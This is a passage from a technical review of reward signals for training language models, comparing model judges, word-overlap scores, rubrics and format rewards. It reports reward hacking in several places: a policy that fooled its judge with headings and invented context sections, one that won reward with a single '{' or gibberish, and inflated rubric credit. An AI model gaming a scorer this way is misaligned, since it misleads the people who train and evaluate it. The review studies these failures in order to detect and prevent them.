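A judge of this kind cannot correct a wrong reference answer, because it compares answers against that reference. Wan and colleagues used a stronger model to screen their training questions and discarded 62% of those from the three original datasets. The screening was strict and also removed questions that had other valid answers, but it still suggests that unreliable references limit both judges and overlap scores.

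### Whether a judge makes format rewards unnecessary

Wan and colleagues also tried a format floor, a small reward for rollouts that ended with an answer the judge rejected. It had almost no effect on accuracy, and they concluded that format rewards are unnecessary. However, they tested only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions.

Comparisons by Jin and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters. Their format reward lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter instruct model and raised that of the base model of the same size. The 14-billion-parameter instruct model also improved, so instruction tuning isn't the whole explanation. Jin and colleagues scored answers by exact match, so the two studies differ in more than the starting model. Repeating the judge experiment with a base model would test the starting model's effect more directly.

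The final agent in the judge experiment also still made format errors. Allowing it to continue after an error raised its score by 1.21 points, so these errors had been preventing some correct answers.

### How headings and bullet points fooled a judge

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a policy that learned to get higher scores from its judge without answering more questions correctly. Su was training models to decline unanswerable questions while keeping their other abilities, and ran 16 combinations of four models and four reward mixtures. In one run, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on HotpotQA alone, changed little for about 400 steps. Then its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions kept out of training, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. GPT-4o judged the answers in both training and testing.

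Su first checked whether the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. At the end of training, the judge accepted 31.3% of responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, but only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference. Among the accepted responses, about 15% contained it. (Su's summary gives this share as 6.7%, but the accompanying table shows that 6.7% is the share of all responses.) The post doesn't explain why the judge accepted 31.3% of this sample when the training curve had reached about 95%.

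Su then had the judge grade the same responses five times. It accepted between 32% and 34% each time, so random variation in its grading could not explain the result. The responses were unusual, though. On HotpotQA, 59% had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. They also used more bold text and bullet points.

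To test whether the formatting was responsible, Su had GPT-4o and then GPT-5 add headings and bullets to responses without changing the answers. The table shows the percentage of these reformatted responses that the original judge accepted.

| Model and test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| HotpotQA-only, SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
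| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| HotpotQA-only, HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

Reformatting helped the untrained model in every case but helped the suspect model in only one of four. Su concludes that the suspect model's high scores came entirely from its formatting. However, GPT-4o and GPT-5 can answer many more factual questions than a 4-billion-parameter model, so they may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. Su could have checked this by counting how many responses contained the reference before and after reformatting. Few of the accepted responses contained the reference, which is stronger evidence that the judge was wrong.

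Su ended the problem by replacing the judge, which had a long prompt with worked examples and three possible grades. The new judge has a five-line prompt for judging whether the two answers are equivalent, and the only grades are "correct" and "incorrect". Su also lowered the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 0, which makes the verdicts less random.

The exploit has not reappeared in many later runs, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it appeared in only one of the 12 original runs that used this judge for training. If the new judge were equally vulnerable and the exploit had a 1-in-12 chance of appearing in each run, there would be a 35% chance of not seeing it in 12 more runs. It would take 35 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. Su doesn't say how many later runs there were. Su also changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered.

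Token F1 would not have rewarded this style, because it penalizes every extra word. Requiring a short final answer would also leave a policy less room for headings and invented context.

### Formatting bias without a reference answer

A judge with no reference answer has less information, so formatting may influence it more. Reward models, which learn from examples of preferred responses to score new ones, usually have no reference answer. To measure the effect of formatting, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses with a particular kind of formatting and removed it. They made 200 pairs for each kind, identical except for the formatting. An unbiased judge should prefer the formatted version about half the time.

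GPT-4 Turbo preferred responses with bold text 89.5% of the time, those with lists 75.75% of the time and those with emojis 86.75% of the time. Some reward models were biased towards only certain kinds of formatting. One preferred bold text 98% of the time but was almost neutral about lists, at 50.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a small amount of training data can create such a bias. They trained a reward model on about 71,600 preference pairs, after removing responses with the relevant formatting, and it preferred lists 51.0% of the time. Adding pairs that favored lists, equal to 0.7% of the dataset, raised this to 77.5%. Adding the same proportion of pairs that favored bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88.0%. Policies trained on biased reward models then used more bold text and lists, especially when they learned from new responses they generated during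 training.

Deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed the bias but discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. A better method gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and training penalized any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. With an adjustment for batches that lacked such formatting, this method reduced the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on other comparisons.

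### Rubrics that reward only what is present

Long answers often have no single reference, so some trainers give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the judge marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. It compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three frontier models as an independent panel of judges.

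Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. One of the most common errors was accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, which resembles the credit F1 gives a near miss.

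A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. On medical questions, the panel, using the rubric, preferred the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were partly to blame. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. In this respect the rubrics resemble word recall. However, their evidence is correlational, and they trained each version only once.

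### Counting words or asking a judge

| | Word overlap | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Almost nothing | A model call for each answer |
| Reproducibility | The same code always gives the same score | Verdicts can vary, and a provider may change or withdraw the model |
| False credit | F1 rewards near misses; exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer | Varies between judges and can rise during training |
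| Auditing | Anyone can recalculate a score | Requires human readers, another judge or a search for the reference |

With 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question, as in the experiments of Wan and colleagues, 320 training steps need up to about 164,000 verdicts from the judge. A cheap judge makes this affordable, but overlap scores can be computed without a model.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers*. Programs that match answers mostly err by rejecting right ones, while judges that generate text mostly err by accepting wrong ones. On one mathematics test, a matching program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Token F1 doesn't fit this pattern because it gives too little credit to some right answers and too much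 to some wrong ones.

They conclude that an error does the most damage when the policy can learn to trigger it, even if it is rare at first. Judges are more vulnerable to such errors than F1. A wrong answer earns partial credit from F1 only if it shares words with the reference, so the policy has to know or guess part of the reference, while a formatting trick that fools a judge can work on any question. A trainer can also use the F1 formula to calculate in advance which answers it over-rewards, but usually has to find a judge's weaknesses by experiment.

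Those experiments can give very different results for the same judge. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases fooled Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% of the time on average. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested a model of the same name with 13 kinds of misleading answer, which fooled it 1.2% of the time on average. The attacks and test questions differed, so neither figure predicts how the judge would behave in another training run. This matters for search agents because *MASKSEARCH* used this model as its training judge and *SearchGym* uses it for testing.

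### Combining string matching with a judge

One kind of hybrid checks the answer with a program first and calls the judge only if the program can't confirm that the answer is right. The judge can then accept correct answers that the program rejected.

Huang and colleagues tested such a hybrid on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by 25.7%. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar method, TinyV, that gained 2.6 to 2.8 points while adding only 6% to the time per step. A hybrid may save less time with a weak search agent, because few of the agent's answers match the reference exactly and the judge has to read nearly all the others.

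This arrangement doesn't protect against a judge that accepts wrong answers, because the program passes those answers to the judge. Huang and colleagues found this after training their judge further to recognize correct answers. The judge became more accurate on a fixed set of examples, but after about 450 steps the policy learned to exploit it by answering with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. The training reward rose while the true success rate fell, even though the matching program was still in place.

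They had better results with xVerify, whose scores stayed within 0.004 of a stronger judge's throughout training. xVerify is trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning, and they suggest that reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict. But Su's original judge was limited to ten tokens, too few for reasoning, and headings still fooled it.

Other hybrids blend two scores. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) bases the reward on a program's verdict and uses a model's score for finer distinctions, such as between partly correct sets of solutions. *SRAS* (2026), which trains a document selector, adds 0.6 times a relaxed F1 to 0.4 times BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. A larger weight on F1 led the selector to overfit to word patterns, and a smaller one slowed learning. *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (2026)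 combines a judge with a reranker, another model that scores answers. It prints only one example, in which the judge and the reranker each scored a different wrong reply highest, but the combined score was highest for the right one.

A trainer more worried about false credit than missed paraphrases could require that the judge accept a response and that the response contain the reference answer. In Su's sample of 150 responses, the judge accepted 47, but only about seven of those contained the reference, so the added requirement would have removed about 40. It would also reject "Trojans" for "the Trojan side", which is the kind of mistake that leads trainers to use a judge.

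## Telling better answers from better-formatted ones

A policy can raise its score in two ways, whether a program or a judge does the scoring. It can get more questions right, or it can put more of its answers in a form the scorer can read. Training reports often give one number that combines both effects.

### Accuracy and the answer rate

Xu and colleagues split a policy's accuracy into its answer rate times its accuracy on answered questions, and this showed that the policy had stopped answering. The same identity can also explain an apparent improvement. In an invented example, a policy answers 60 of 100 questions before training and gets 24 right. After training, it answers 90 and gets 36 right. Accuracy has risen from 0.24 to 0.36, but 40% of the answers are right in both cases, so the whole gain comes from the answer rate.

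A policy that finishes more often is more useful, but a higher token limit or a clearer prompt might have had the same effect. If the 30 newly answered questions are harder than the first 60, the policy has also improved somewhat at answering, but the identity doesn't show this because accuracy on answered questions is still 40%. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that the policy answered both before and after training.

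*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison on factual questions. The table shows how many questions ended without an extractable answer and how accurate the compared models were on the questions they all attempted.

| Model | No answer | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% |
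| 14B, trained to imitate reasoning | 102 | 10.5% |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| 32B, trained to imitate reasoning | 76 | 17.5% |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 81 | 34.6% |

The trained Qwen models attempted far more questions but were no more accurate on the shared ones. Tu and colleagues call this "attempt inflation" and count it among the drawbacks of reinforcement learning, but attempts rose nearly as much in the models that only imitated worked reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on shared questions, by contrast, rose by 7.1 points.

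### Training on format and length alone

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from a reward that doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on mathematics problems with such a reward. Their format reward is 1 if the response puts valid mathematical notation in a box and 0 otherwise, so a box that is empty or contains "x +* 2" scores 0.

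A second version adds a reward for length. If x is the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, the length reward is 1 − (1 − 2x)² for x up to 0.5 and 1 − 2(2x − 1)² above that. The reward peaks at 1 at half the maximum length and falls to −1 at the maximum. A malformed response can earn at most 0 in total.

The training used GRPO, with eight responses per problem and about 17,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023 tests.

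| Starting model | Untrained | Right answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B variant | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mistral-7B variant | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

Xin and colleagues point out that training with a reward for format and length always reached more than 90% of the score from training on right answers. Both scores include what the model could already do before training, which raises the ratio. The 72-billion-parameter model reached 97% of the score from training on right answers, but only 78% of the gain from that training.

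The 7-billion-parameter model's 3.8-point lead over training on right answers is also unreliable. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions but makes up a third of the average, so two extra right answers there account for 2.2 of the 3.8 points.

A separate test on MATH500 gives both format and answer accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, so we can use the identity to split the gain in answer accuracy. The format reward raised the share of well-formed responses from 87.3% to 96.3% and answer accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. Assuming that only well-formed responses were counted as correct, accuracy among them rose from 70.7% to 72.8%, and better formatting accounts for 6.4 of the 8.4 points gained. Under the same assumption, training on correct answers raised accuracy among well-formed responses to 77.9%, and better formatting accounts for 5.4 of the 12.3 points gained.

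The model already had most of the ability it needed. Given 64 attempts per problem, the untrained version solved 94.0% of MATH500 at least once, and no trained version exceeded 94.4%. With the format reward alone, accuracy stopped improving after about 15 training steps.

### A format reward that destroyed accuracy

A small open testbed from 2026 produced the opposite result. Its author used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K and tested it on 50 others. The prompt asked for step-by-step work with the final answer in tags. Accuracy here is the share of responses whose last number was right.

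| Reward | Format compliance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 to 1.000 | 0.228 to 0.025 |
| Right answer only | 0.390 to 0.062 | 0.258 to 0.335 |
| 0.7 right answer + 0.3 format | 0.390 to 0.838 | 0.258 to 0.325 |

Under the format reward, most of the drop in accuracy came within 20 steps, by which point format compliance had reached 0.968 and accuracy had fallen to 0.060. After that, nearly every response earned the same reward, so training had no signal to raise accuracy again.

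In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute differences like this to what the model can already do, measured by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. A format reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 40.8 to 55.3 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 32.5 to 31.5. Rewarding correct answers worked better for both models, bringing their scores to 71.0 and 38.6. On a set of logic puzzles that Qwen could hardly solve, the format reward left its score at 1.5, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 42.6.

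This explains why a format reward might have no effect on a weak model, but not why it would remove nine-tenths of the accuracy. The 0.5-billion-parameter model could also solve many of these problems, getting 46% right when it always chose the most likely next token rather than sampling as in the table above.

More likely, the small model learned to skip the written steps. The tags earn full credit whatever comes before them, and a model that small needs written steps to do arithmetic. The published results don't include response lengths, so this is a guess. The format reward of Xin and colleagues doesn't require reasoning either, since a bare "1" in a box would earn full credit. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the policy produces, and a model specialised in mathematics may rarely box an answer without working it out first.

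### Untrained scores that are too low

Some of the gain from format rewards may also come from underestimating the model's score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, reviewed seven reinforcement learning papers and found that most reported a much lower score for the untrained model than other evaluations had. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that a format reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 16.4 points and that even random rewards raised it by 21.4. Its baseline was about 49%, whereas other groups report about 64% for the same untrained model. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer parsing might therefore match some of the gains without training.

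A reader objected that a better test setup might raise the trained models' scores just as much. Chandak and colleagues agreed that both should be re-tested, but as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released.

The results of Xin and colleagues give a partial answer. Their untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.8% on MATH500 when it always chose the likeliest token and 61.7% when it sampled. The model trained on format alone scored about 73% and 70.1%. Sampling raised only the untrained model's score, which reduced the apparent gain from about 22 points to 8.4.

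Another reason for caution is that Wu, Zhang and colleagues report gains from random or wrong rewards mainly in Qwen2.5 models on well-known tests, which the models may have seen before. When *Mirage or Method?* gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word 21.2% of the time. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because the format reward also raised the model's score from 27.2 to 37.2 on a set of puzzles about invented operations, none of which it reproduced.

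### How well the scorers agree with people

Question answering has the same problem, because token F1 depends heavily on how the model phrases an answer. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about long conversations, using three different answer prompts. Average F1 was 18.7%, 36.1% and 52.9%, with the highest score coming from a prompt that asked for terse answers. A policy trained on F1 could gain 30 points just by learning to be brief, so a fair baseline is an untrained model prompted to answer briefly.

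Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, compared the scorers with human graders. They sampled 200 questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and dropped 39 because the reference answer was wrong. Eight models answered the other 161, and a person marked each of the 1,288 answers right or wrong. The average correlation with those marks was:

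| Scorer | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.22 |
| Token F1, counted as right from 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 72B as judge | 0.85 |

No F1 threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 raised its correlation above 0.45. These figures probably understate how well overlap scores would work on a trained search agent. The eight models wrote out their reasoning and tended to answer in sentences, and one of them never matched a reference exactly. An agent trained to give short answers would have fewer correct answers marked wrong because of their wording.

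The best judge was weakest on questions about occupations, with a correlation of 0.35. One question asked what profession two people shared, and the reference answer was "actor". The judge accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", which the human grader marked wrong. That list has an F1 score of only 0.22, so F1 was closer to the human grade than the judge was. A policy might learn to write such lists if a judge kept accepting them.

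In other recent checks, judges' verdicts matched people's on 92.7% of 300 answers in *AMA-Bench* (2026) and 92.8% of 3,313 list items in *ListQA* (2026). For *EnronQA* (2025), an author read 100 answers that the judge had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, and disagreed with the judge on two in each group.

Overlap scores work better when answers are short names. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tested F1 in place of a judge for deciding which of a model's answers meant the same thing. It then measured how well the trained model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using F1 lowered this score by at most 0.019 on HotpotQA, but by 0.149 for one model and 0.131 for another on a dataset with full-sentence answers. The best F1 threshold was 0.5 for Llama and Mistral models but 0.8 for Qwen.

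### The most accurate scorer may not be the best reward

All these agreement rates describe answers from models that were not trying to please the scorer. The testbed's author checked whether a more accurate scorer also makes a better reward, using three ways of finding the final answer in a response:

- The lenient extractor accepts the right number anywhere in the response.
- The last-number extractor takes the final number.
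- The strict extractor takes only what is inside the answer tags.

The author compared the extractors' verdicts on 500 responses with those of a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had agreed with hand labels on 48 of 50 responses. In this table, F1 measures agreement with the judge, not word overlap. The author then trained one model with each extractor as the reward. The last two columns give the trained models' accuracy on 50 problems. In the first of these columns, the models always chose the most likely token and the judge graded the answers. In the second, the models sampled their tokens and were graded on the last number in each response.

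| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Judge's accuracy after training | Last-number accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Strict | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 0.480 | 0.282 |
| No training | | | | 0.460 | 0.265 |

The last-number extractor was the most accurate measure but, according to the judge, the worst reward. This evidence is weak because the drop from 0.460 to 0.320 is only seven problems out of 50, each reward had one run, and the order changes in the final column. Still, there are good reasons to expect that a measure's accuracy won't predict how well it works as a reward.

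An agreement rate is an average over the answers a model writes now, but training changes those answers. A scorer that is 99% reliable can be wrong almost every time once the policy learns to trigger the scorer's rare errors, as Su's policy did with headings.

Other errors fade with training. The strict extractor missed most correct answers because the untrained model left out the tags, which a policy soon learns to add. With GRPO, an error that lowers every reward in a group equally has no effect. A reward therefore needs to rank the policy's attempts correctly, including attempts it has not made yet. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu et al.) also cites earlier work in which more accurate learned reward models did not always train better policies.

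The identity also applies to the strict run. The run's score on its own measure nearly tripled, from 0.100 to 0.270, but about two-thirds of that gain came from adding tags. Format compliance rose from 0.417 to 0.890, while accuracy among tagged answers rose from 24% to 30%.

### Checks that separate the two

The most useful check is to score held-out questions with a metric that was not used in training. If the reward was F1, the check can use exact match and a judge. If the reward was a judge's verdict, it can count how many accepted answers contain the reference. Reports should give the answer rate with every accuracy figure. Tu and colleagues also recommend testing any judge by changing its prompt and the format of the answers, and reporting how much the scores change.

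Logging each part of the reward separately shows which parts account for a rise in the total. In the testbed's combined run, the total reward rose from 0.381 to 0.570, and format accounted for 71% of that increase despite having only 30% of the weight. The total can mislead even when accuracy is improving, as with the format floor in the Leiden runs, and it can hide a decline in accuracy, as in Verma's search agent.

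Someone also has to read the answers, starting with those that earned a high reward and failed the independent metric. If 5% of them share a trick, a reader who looks at 50 has a 92% chance of seeing it. A few answers that did well on both are also worth reading, in case the reward and the metric have the same weakness.

Finally, the test needs enough questions. Verma reports a peak of 66.7% on about 36 TriviaQA questions, which became 55.6% on 500. The score on Natural Questions fell from 41.7% to 35.0%. For a model that gets about half its answers right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n):

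| Questions | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

The 11-point drop is well within the margin of error for 36 questions. A drop was also more likely than a rise, because the first figure was a peak.

Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing between checkpoints and says this is enough to detect a 5-point gap. Whether it is enough depends on how the checkpoints are compared. If they answer different questions, the margin of error on the gap is about 6.2 points. If they answer the same 500 questions and exactly one is right on 20% of them, it is about 3.9 points. In this second case, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 1,900 questions. More questions don't reduce the variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.
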